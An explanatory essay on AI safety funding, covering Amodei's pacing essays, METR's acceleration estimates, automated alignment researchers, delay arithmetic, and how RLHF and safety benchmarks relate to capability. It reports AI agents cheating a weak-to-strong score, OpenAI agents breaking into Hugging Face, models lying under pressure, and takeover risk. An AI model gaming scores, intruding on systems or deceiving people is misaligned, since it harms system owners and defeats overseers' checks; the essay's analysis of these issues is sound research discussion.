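Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the best-known defender of integrated development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he asks what anyone would have done with the extra time if the industry had paused in 2023, as an open letter proposed. The models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people in any significant way, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can act coherently as agents and deceive people significantly, and Amodei calls them an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well.

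The view also rests partly on a commercial argument. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top", in which a responsible company attracts staff and customers, and its rivals copy it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. After a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become more interested in that practice. Customers sometimes have the same effect. For example, a bank that lets an agent handle payments will pay more for one that doesn't invent transactions. OpenAI's leaders also want to keep building. The company's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and credits competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power.

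Supporters of safety-first funding can accept most of this. Safety researchers need access to strong models, but that is no reason to train the next one sooner, because they could spend another year studying existing models. Amodei now wants roughly that. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment.

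The race to the top is harder to assess. Amodei concedes that it works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that a company can set an example from second place, and that Anthropic's own standards are still far too low. Rivals who copy Anthropic would then copy both its speed and its inadequate precautions. Customers also put little pressure on companies to fix failures they never see. Even where safety and profit coincide, companies may be doing too little. Mowshowitz had argued in July that all the frontier developers were "massively underinvesting" in alignment even by the standard of their own interests, because safer models would sell better.

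### AI systems as safety researchers

A bolder version of the integrated view is that capable AI will do the safety research itself. A developer that spends money on capability would then be buying cheap future safety researchers.

AI is already speeding up capability research. The fullest evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80%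 of the current acceleration to help from AI.

Two experiments in 2026 tested whether AI can do the same for safety. In the first, described in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. The weak model stands for people, and the strong model for a future system too clever for people to check. A score of 0 means the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means it performs as well as it possibly could.

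Two human researchers spent seven days refining known methods and reached 0.23. After five more days and about $18,000 of computing, the Claude agents reached 0.97. Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which the agents had not practised on. But when Anthropic tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, there was no statistically significant improvement. Some agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and instructed the strong model to choose that answer.

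*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes the second, broader experiment, in which teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including lying under pressure and agreeing with a user's false beliefs. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score from several public tests. A separate evaluator rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities and kept one test hidden from the agents. The best methods reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour, did well on the hidden tests and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

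Chen and his co-authors also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers for seven of the ten problems. On all seven, the agents found a better method than the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because each person had at most eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents were still far cheaper, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a person.

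In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. The model trained on that data scored 65% on a simulated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. This is better evidence about real products than the April trial, although the audit covered only the ten problems that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

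All of this work had a score to improve, which much of alignment research lacks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, separates "crisp" tasks, where experts can readily agree on whether an answer is right, from "fuzzy" ones, where they may not. The hardest fuzzy tasks are ones where human judgement is reliably wrong, such as judging how well a laboratory test of honesty predicts the behaviour of a much more capable model that has real power.

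Combining evidence is another problem. Suppose five tests each have a 10% chance of missing a deceptive model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 1 in 100,000. If all five share one flaw, the chance could be as high as 1 in 10. Agents built from the same model with the same training are likely to share flaws, so a large amount of automated research could make people much too confident.

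Bowkis and colleagues also expect the errors to be harder to find than human ones, because training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents make some odd mistakes too, and might, for example, reveal to a model that it is being tested by naming a file "scheming_test.py". In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier errors, but an error in alignment research may not be exposed until a dangerous system is released.

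Automation therefore works for failures that someone already knows how to measure, and there is no comparable evidence for the rest. This favours capability research, where success is usually easier to score. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because the worst failures might appear only during agentic work lasting days, which would make each experiment take far longer than 30 minutes. Better models do make better safety researchers, as the integrated view holds. But if the same models speed up capability research more, safety falls further behind unless someone deliberately gives it more computing power. Automation is arguably a reason to reserve a share for safety and to spend more of the money on designing tests.

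### What a delay would cost

Moving staff and chips away from capability research would probably delay the benefits of better AI. Amodei feels this personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If that is even roughly right, a delay would lead to many deaths that AI could have prevented.

Whether delaying powerful AI would save lives depends on how much the delay would reduce the risk of extinction, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year. If powerful AI would prevent a third of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to 20 million deaths. Extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people now alive, about 400 times as many. The delay would therefore save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about a quarter of a percentage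 point. Using Jones's value of $10 million per life, economic losses would raise that threshold by nearly 0.1 percentage points if the delay cost each American $8,500, a tenth of a year's output per head.

On these figures, someone who puts the total risk at 0.1% should oppose a year's delay, because even eliminating the risk would not outweigh the harm of waiting. Someone who puts it at 10% should accept the delay if it removes about a thirtieth of the risk. The reduction needed to justify the delay would be much smaller if we counted future generations. It would also be smaller if we expected AI to do less for medicine, because we would lose less by waiting.

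The same calculation assumes that everyone waits. If only one developer slows down, its rivals may take the lead, and they may be less careful. RogerDearnaley made this argument in a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). If Anthropic thinks that things have an 80% chance of going well if it leads and a 60% chance if anyone else does, then losing the lead by stopping alone would lower the chance of a good outcome.

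A short delay can still be worthwhile, depending on the probability *q* that it loses the lead. Let *g* be the number of percentage points by which the extra safety work improves on 80% if the lead holds. The delay is worthwhile when *g* is greater than 20*q*/(1 − *q*).

| Chance that the delay loses the lead | Improvement needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1 points |
| 10% | 2.2 points |
| 25% | 6.7 points |
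| 50% | 20 points |

If the extra work brought an even chance of losing the lead, it would have to make success certain just to offset that risk. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over another American company, but only about 12 to 23% of a 6-to-12-month lead over China. Competition is therefore a much stronger argument against one company slowing down alone than against all American companies slowing down together.

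Anyone who makes this argument also assumes that their own company is the careful one. If OpenAI's leaders think the same 20-point gap favours them, both companies will keep going for the same reason.

The lead over China is not fixed either. In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argued that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese developers would have less advanced algorithms to steal and weaker American models to learn from through distillation (training a model on a stronger one's outputs). Amodei wants to combine a slowdown with strict controls on exports to China, and Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

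In the worked example that Gan borrowed, the AI Futures Project supposes that regulation could cut the chance of an irreversible AI takeover from 75% to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead. If the risk is that high, the benefits lost to a delay of a few years would hardly affect the decision. The project's forecasters say they are highly uncertain about both alignment and the speed of progress, and people who disagree about delay are often disagreeing about the risk.

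Supporters of safety-first funding can also limit the harm from delay by choosing where the resources come from. One of the AI Futures Project's options would require developers to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and, in time, 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for capability research. Hospitals and businesses could keep using existing models. But under the 50% share and square-root rule in Gan's model, cutting capability research to 5% would slow it to about a third of its former pace, so patients who need a discovery that depends on a better model would still wait longer.

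### Whether more money would help

Some people who take the danger seriously think research grants are a poor way to reduce it. The blog The Counterfactual argued in 2026 that safety research cannot absorb billions of dollars because the field has only a few thousand people and 30 to 60 grantmakers. It noted that Coefficient Giving's technical safety team gave out $140 million in one year with three investigators, or nearly $47 million each. It proposed putting billions into media campaigns and political organising instead, because people in those fields already know how to spend such sums. It contrasted the $105 million the AI industry spent on federal lobbying in 2025 with the $310,000 spent that year by the CAIS Action Fund, which lobbies for AI safety.

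But the same post quotes Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, as saying that the team tripled its staff, roughly tripled its grants and kept about the same impact per dollar. That is an insider's impression, but it suggests that the field lacked people to assess projects more than it lacked projects, and a funder can hire assessors. The Counterfactual also proposes training grantmakers and paying senior capability researchers $500,000 to $1 million a year to move to safety. Hiring a thousand of them at the higher salary would cost $1 billion a year. The limit on how much money the field can absorb is probably real for next year's budget but much weaker over five years.

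Funders can spend money faster on computing power than on hiring. At the $22 an hour that Anthropic paid in its April experiment, $1 billion would run about 5,200 automated researchers around the clock for a year. It is unclear how much they would achieve. Anthropic's alignment team writes that the main bottleneck is shifting from proposing and running experiments to designing tests that agents can improve on without merely learning to pass them. Few people can design such tests well, and more funding won't quickly increase their number.

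The second objection is that developers can spend a budget labelled "safety" on capability research. The AI Futures Project takes this seriously, because most research will probably mix the two and a regulator will know less about it than the company does. It proposes making companies publish the code and results from their safety computing. A company would then gain little by hiding capability research there, since it would fund the work alone and share the benefit with its competitors. The project suggests reserving around 5% of computing power at first, which would be tolerable even if companies spent all of it on capability, and raising the share to about 25% if the results are good.

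Requiring publication also has a drawback, because a company that has to publish everything will avoid using its best models and production code in safety experiments, and the results may be less relevant to the systems that matter. The proposal allows some redactions, with outside auditors checking that companies don't use them to hide capability advances. The proposal would be much harder to game than a figure in a company's accounts, but no government has tried it.

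The Counterfactual raises a third objection, that without legislation developers can ignore whatever the research finds. This would apply even if researchers spent every dollar well. OpenAI's conduct in June supports the objection, since its monitoring worked and staff let the test continue anyway. Companies voluntarily adopt safety methods that are cheap or improve the product, but they have less reason to adopt one that delays a release.

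However, laws can require only tests that exist. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind who signs as Xerxes said in July that people can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep doing so when it matters. A law requiring the second test could not be enforced yet, because no such test exists. Research and regulation compete for the same donors, but each makes the other more useful. The Counterfactual makes a good case that donors neglect politics, but a weaker one against reserving computing power inside companies, since that needs no new grantmakers and would itself be a form of regulation.

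### Slowing capability research as well

Many people inside the companies now think that more safety research will not be enough unless capability research can also slow down. The employees' letter of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", had 1,224 signatures by the next day, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and both their companies endorsed it. In an early tally, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind.

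The letter argues that automated AI research might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. It asked only for the tools to slow down, so people could sign whether or not they thought a slowdown was already necessary. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training, and now rather wished it were harder. He also mentioned antitrust law, which may restrict an agreement among competitors to slow down.

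Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates stopping the race to superintelligence, thought the letter still played down the danger. He argued that the authorities would close a bridge at once if experts disagreed about whether its chance of collapsing was small or very large. He also doubts that security measures could contain an AI that was rapidly improving itself. He does not consider a larger safety budget a solution if development continues. Mowshowitz shares much of his alarm but defends the letter's vague wording, because a blunter letter would have attracted fewer signatures.

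Amodei's September essay went further than the letter by calling for a slowdown. Two things had persuaded him. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

- Developers would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they could check safety practices and commitments.
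- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify it.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. In the November essay, Amodei listed five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improving AI, and a rule tying higher capability to better safety and security. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

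He also announced that Anthropic had postponed the first and largest stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve alignment and protect the model's weights from theft. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable models. According to Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, the company will also move more than 100 additional engineers to safety. OpenAI said the same day that it had taken a similar step with its next flagship model.

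These commitments have more substance than most of the industry's earlier promises because they include numbers. Reassigning engineers comes closest to safety-first funding, although 100 people is under 2% of the 5,567 employees LinkedIn listed for Anthropic in July. The 14-day wait is very short. The AI Futures Project's version would let companies use only models that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier.

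Critics also question Amodei's motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks his concern comes second to his commercial ambitions. Karpf argues that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's stock market listing. Karpf also rejects the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, because banks admit supervisors only when governments force them to. He expects evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the engineers around them to apply eventually for jobs at the company. He compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop Enron's accounting fraud.

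METR's study of Anthropic gives some support to both sides. METR published an uncomfortable conclusion about how fast the company was moving, and a captured evaluator might have softened it. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster, so outsiders must largely take METR's word for the reasons behind the conclusion.

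The training delay is harder still to check. On LessWrong, the commenter Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had just finished the first stage of training on some new models and planned to use its chips for later stages anyway. In that case, Anthropic would give up very little by delaying. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Investors evidently didn't expect the delay to do much harm, but one day's share price for a company that had listed less than two weeks earlier is poor evidence of anything more.

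### What would change each side's mind

The most damaging evidence against integrated development would be a serious failure that more experience with strong models did not help to fix. If each generation of models misbehaved in ways the previous one had shown no sign of, building the next one would be a bad way to learn. Supporters of safety-first funding should concede part of their case if automated researchers succeed on problems where no score measures progress. Outsiders could test this by planting a fault in a model, without revealing what kind, and checking whether the automated researchers find it and honestly estimate what they might have missed. Repeated success on faults that human experts overlook would weaken the case for a protected safety budget, at least as long as safety research got enough of the automated researchers' time.

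The two sides of the debate over delay mostly need better estimates of the same quantities. A safety-first supporter should oppose slowing down if the risk proves to be well under 1%, or if the extra time doesn't measurably improve safety. Someone worried about China should accept a slowdown if inspectors could verify that Chinese developers were slowing too, or if the American lead grew to several years.

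People who think money is the wrong way to make AI safer should reconsider if the billions in new grants in 2026 produce methods that developers adopt without legal pressure, even when doing so puts them at a real disadvantage. If the grants produce papers that no developer uses, their supporters should move money into politics and regulation. To be persuaded, critics such as Karpf would need to see Anthropic keep a commitment that puts it at a disadvantage while a rival overtakes it, as confirmed by evaluators whom the company neither pays nor can dismiss. Amodei has said that the delay will continue past January if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress on safety. That would be an early test if a competitor releases a stronger model first.

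## Whether safety research also advances capabilities

The case for moving money to safety and the case for sharing safety work both depend on safety research being different from capability research, but the two often overlap. If a developer moves 100 researchers to safety, and a third of what they produce would also make its next model stronger, the developer gives up less capability than it appears to, and the public gets less extra safety than would be expected from the budget. If the developer publishes everything, its rivals get that third too. Both problems are minor if the share is only 2%.

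### How a safety method made chatbots useful

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the clearest case of safety research that advanced capabilities. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn a reward, so someone has to write a formula for the reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. It is unclear how to write that formula in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough version often produces a robot that earns the reward without doing what people wanted. They linked this problem to wider concerns about AI systems whose goals differ from ours. Their remedy was to learn the reward from people's choices, in a repeating cycle:

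1. The system acts, and a person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long.
2. The person picks the better clip or calls them equal.
3. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices.
4. The system trains to earn as much predicted reward as possible, which produces new behaviour to compare.

The reward model gives each clip a total score. If two clips score *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is:

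*P* = exp(*r*₁) / (exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂))

A one-point lead in score means a 73% chance of being chosen, and a two-point lead means 88%, much as a gap in chess ratings predicts who will win. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's actual choices. With about an hour of human time, the method taught a simulated robot to do a backflip.

OpenAI then applied the method to GPT-3, a language model that predicted the next word of web text and often failed to do what its user wanted. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write example answers for GPT-3 to imitate, and then to rank the model's own answers. The researchers trained a reward model on the rankings and used it to train GPT-3 further. They called the result InstructGPT.

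The contractors preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks such as summarising a text, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

This training was real progress on safety, and by the contractors' judgement it also improved the model's answers more than a hundredfold increase in size did. It didn't give the model more knowledge. Scores fell on several public tests of reading and translation, although the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training text back in. But pleasing users with a hundredth of the parameters is a capability gain, because it cuts the cost of running the model.

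OpenAI used RLHF again for ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that 100 million people a month were using ChatGPT by January.

### The dispute over RLHF

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work, still defends it in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He argues that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until the basic solutions work. More ambitious schemes, such as debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, use the same components. He also thinks that the commercial effect was small, because training a model on good example conversations works nearly as well, and that companies would have developed RLHF anyway once it mattered to them. His "wild guess" is that his work from 2017 to 2020 brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

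Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He saw RLHF as almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He thought ChatGPT had advanced capability research as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano gave more credit to the free chat interface and to two years of improvement in the underlying models that the public hadn't noticed.

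Habryka and Christiano turned out to disagree less than this suggests. Habryka guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was only 2 to 5% of it. Christiano estimated that the whole ChatGPT release, including the interface, brought powerful AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks.

The commenters relied on two comparisons. The first was between OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which had learned from highly rated answers, and its successor, text-davinci-003, which added RLHF. Christiano considered the difference modest, but OpenAI may have changed other things at the same time. The second involved Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so erratically in February 2023 that Habryka called it economically unviable. Commenters believed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, though some blamed its behavior on careless training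 instead. Neither comparison isolates the effect of RLHF. It probably mattered more commercially than Christiano allowed, but someone else would very likely have developed it within a few years, since it gave customers what they wanted.

Another commenter argued that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, safety researchers added nothing, and if not, safety researchers sped up AI. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters. That is true, but it applies to the harm as well as the benefit. He also conceded that most of the follow-up research did not work well on models of GPT-3's size, so safety researchers could have waited. The argument that companies would have done it anyway is a reasonable defence of past work but a poor reason to spend a safety budget on the next method of this kind.

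### Which safety scores rise with capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked beyond RLHF for a general pattern by comparing models' scores on safety tests with their general capability. To measure capability, they took the results of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put every test on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to find the weighted sum of the twelve results that varied most between models. This sum, which they used as the capability score, accounted for about 71% of the variation, so a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others. Llama-3 70B scored 4.58, for example, and the older and smaller Llama-2 7B scored −1.86.

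They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average. In every row below, a higher benchmark score means a safer model.

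| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Understanding long passages (QuALITY, used in oversight research) | 0.89 |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people would prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA, used in oversight research) | 0.78 |
| Avoiding discriminatory decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 0.33 |
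| Resisting jailbreaks, three kinds of attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Avoiding ruthless behaviour in text games (MACHIAVELLI) | −0.50 |
| Not just telling users what they want to hear (sycophancy) | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −0.88 |

Around half of the benchmarks largely measured capability. A company could train a bigger model and advertise its higher TruthfulQA score as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. The choice of metric can matter as much as the subject being tested. Two common measures of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy had correlations of 0.96 and 0.20 with accuracy itself. The first correlation is higher because that measure also rewards correct answers.

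These correlations show how safety scores change as models become more capable. Leakage depends instead on how capability changes when researchers make a model safer. Stronger models contain more knowledge of biological weapons, for instance, but a method for removing that knowledge would hardly help a rival build a stronger model. The high correlations matter more for funding, because a safety budget achieves little by raising ETHICS scores if bigger models will do better on that test anyway.

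The study is also a little unfair to scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise AI systems whose work people can't fully check. Researchers in this area use hard questions from QuALITY and GPQA to test whether a weaker judge can tell right answers from wrong ones, which a model's own score on those questions doesn't measure.

### What later tests add

The best later evidence comes from *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether a model will say what it believes, whereas TruthfulQA mostly tests whether it knows the truth. The researchers ask a factual question neutrally to establish the model's belief, then give it a task that pressures it to state something else, such as writing publicity for someone with an awkward fact to hide. They count a lie if the model contradicts its own belief. At least up to early 2025, scale alone clearly did not make models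 more honest. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training correlated at 0.87 with accuracy and at −0.60 with honesty. Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27%.

Results for agents are less clear. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, used two knowledge tests to measure the capability of about 20 models from 2024 and 2025. Capability correlated at 0.60 with success at multi-step retail tasks, at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and at 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. With about 40 models, the last two correlations changed to −0.16 and 0.34. An apparent trade-off between two of the safety benchmarks also disappeared when the sample grew from 7 models to 18. Correlations from a couple of dozen models are evidently unstable, and those in *Safetywashing* come from samples of about the same size. Models of similar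 capability from different companies also had different safety scores, which suggests that safety depends on developers' choices as well as scale.

*LPS-Bench* (2026) found that agents better at following instructions were generally safer on long computer tasks, but that capability alone was not enough to make them safe. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, concludes that training aimed at safety reduced agents' vulnerability much more than general improvement would predict.

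Combining safety tests into one score hides these differences. *SSP-Bench* (2026) ranked models by a single score built from nine safety tests and by a test that generates new attacks, and the two rankings were almost uncorrelated (−0.04). A developer's overall safety score is therefore weak evidence of whether its safety work was separate from its capability work.

### The alignment tax

Testing the same model before and after safety training shows more directly what the training does to capability. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax on reasoning as the fall in a model's reasoning score after safety training. If the score rises instead, the safety work has produced a capability gain that a rival would want to copy.

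Anthropic's early results suggested that aligning large models reduces their capabilities little or not at all. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) found that modest alignment interventions did not compromise the performance of large models. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), RLHF made small models worse on a wide range of tests. But models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters showed an "alignment bonus", doing better on tasks for which they had seen no examples. RLHF also made models already trained on code better at programming.

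Recent measurements of how alignment affects capabilities vary widely. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025), raising the strength of alignment from 0 to 2 lowered a small Llama model's score on school mathematics problems from 57.0% to 54.7%, and a small Qwen model's from 82.2% to 65.5%. Both models' scores on TruthfulQA rose to about 61%.

Safety training can also reduce the general ability of models that reason at length before answering. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment with two sets of safety training data, in which better safety came with a greater loss of ability. But part of the loss seems to arise because developers often take safety examples from another model, which reasons differently from the one being trained. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning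 Models* (2026) tested a method that rewrites the examples to match the trained model's reasoning. Average reasoning accuracy was 30.2% and 21.2% higher than with ordinary training on the same two datasets, and the models stayed as safe.

The tax at a frontier developer is probably smaller than the worst of these figures. The Llama and Qwen models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Anthropic found the tax mainly in small models, although its finding predates models trained to reason at length. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation research, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together rather than assuming that one reduces the other. OpenAI's monitoring overhead is a different kind of tax because it needn't make the model less capable.

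*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) points out that a safety method is more likely to be adopted if it takes little away from a model's general ability. Its own method, which adds synthetic text about AI to a model's earliest training data, made models better behaved with only a marginal effect on general ability. Companies have the most reason to keep a safety method from rivals when it also improves the product, so the easiest methods to share would be those that barely change general ability in either direction.

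### Ranking safety work by the capability it carries

The table below ranks the work by how much it would help a rival, from most to least. The first and last places are fairly certain, but someone could reasonably order the middle rows differently.

| Kind of work | What a rival could gain | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Preference training and oversight of stronger models | A more useful model, and a way to train it on tasks people can't check | Strong for RLHF, weaker for newer methods |
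| Evaluations of dangerous abilities | Techniques that bring out a model's best performance | Mostly expert judgement |
| Interpretability | Ideas for better designs or training | A few isolated cases |
| Training for honesty | A product that customers trust more | Moderate, from tests of older models |
| Misuse safeguards | Cheaper filters | Moderate, but mostly indirect |
| Verification methods and shared protocols | Very little | Expert judgement |

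Oversight research can also advance capabilities because any reliable way to judge answers that people can't judge unaided can serve as a training signal. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues note that researchers increasingly use the term "scalable oversight" for step-by-step feedback that improves models' performance at mathematics. The weak-to-strong methods that Anthropic's automated researchers worked on in 2026 are, by definition, successful when they improve the strong model's performance.

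Better control could also speed up capability research without improving any test score. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that developers can't make good use of uncontrollable systems for automated research, so alignment problems may hold capabilities back. Control also helps whoever holds the model, whatever their aims. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) warns that some alignment methods may increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, and proposes that technical alignment papers include a short assessment of that risk. Oversight is still worth spending safety money on, since nobody can safely rely on a powerful system they can't supervise. But because better control can also make systems more useful, companies have commercial reasons to pay for much of this work themselves.

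Evaluations of dangerous abilities are harder to classify because a single project can contain both harmless and sensitive parts. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers what countries such as the United States and China would risk by working together, and much of its reasoning applies to companies too. To find out whether a model could help make a weapon, evaluators need techniques that bring out its best performance, and those techniques can also improve a product. The paper's example is the instruction to "think step by step", which made language models much better at many tasks. That instruction came from general AI research, so it isn't a documented case of safety work advancing capabilities. A precise test of a dangerous ability could also give a developer a target to train towards. Software for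 running tests carries much less risk, and the UK's AI Security Institute already publishes its own, called Inspect.

Interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, could in principle reveal how to build a better one, and this has happened on a small scale. In 2022, a Stanford-led team designing H3, a faster alternative to the standard language model architecture, tested its designs on a simple recall task inspired by Anthropic's interpretability research. Other uses of interpretability don't obviously make models more capable. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) raised a Llama model's honesty score on MASK from 54% to between 76% and 81% by adjusting the model's internal activity as it ran. *Safetywashing* left interpretability out because the field had no established benchmarks, so interpretability's place in the middle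 of the table is little more than a guess. One important discovery about how models learn could move it to the top.

Honesty training looks fairly separable from capabilities research, provided that researchers measure honesty and not accuracy. A rival who copied a good method would get a more trustworthy product, but not a model that could solve harder problems. Most misuse safeguards would give a rival even less. A filter that recognises requests for help with a pathogen contains no information about how to train a stronger model, and jailbreak resistance did not improve with scale in *Safetywashing*. A rival who copied the filter would mainly save the cost of developing one. Criminals could use a description of the filter's weaknesses, so developers have reasons for secrecy that have little to do with competition.

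Bucknall and colleagues consider verification methods and shared protocols the most suitable areas for cooperation between rivals. A method for proving how much computing power a training run used would let one developer check another's claim without improving either one's model. Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, mostly record what everyone involved already knows. In some cases, though, inspectors might learn about a data centre's hardware or security, and mathematical proofs about a model might reveal properties its developer didn't know about.

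## When rivals gain by sharing safety research

Safety methods cost money to develop, so a company needs a reason to give one away, even if it would barely help a rival compete. Economists have studied a similar choice in other industries, where firms sometimes do research together and then compete for the same customers. In the standard model, from d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (1988), firms that plan their research together may do either more or less research than they would separately, depending on how easily one firm's results reach the other.

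### A model of joint research

Two firms make the same product. Each decides how much research to do and then how much to produce. Research lowers the cost of making each unit. If firm 1 does an amount *x*₁ of research and firm 2 does *x*₂, firm 1's cost per unit is:

*A* − *x*₁ − *βx*₂

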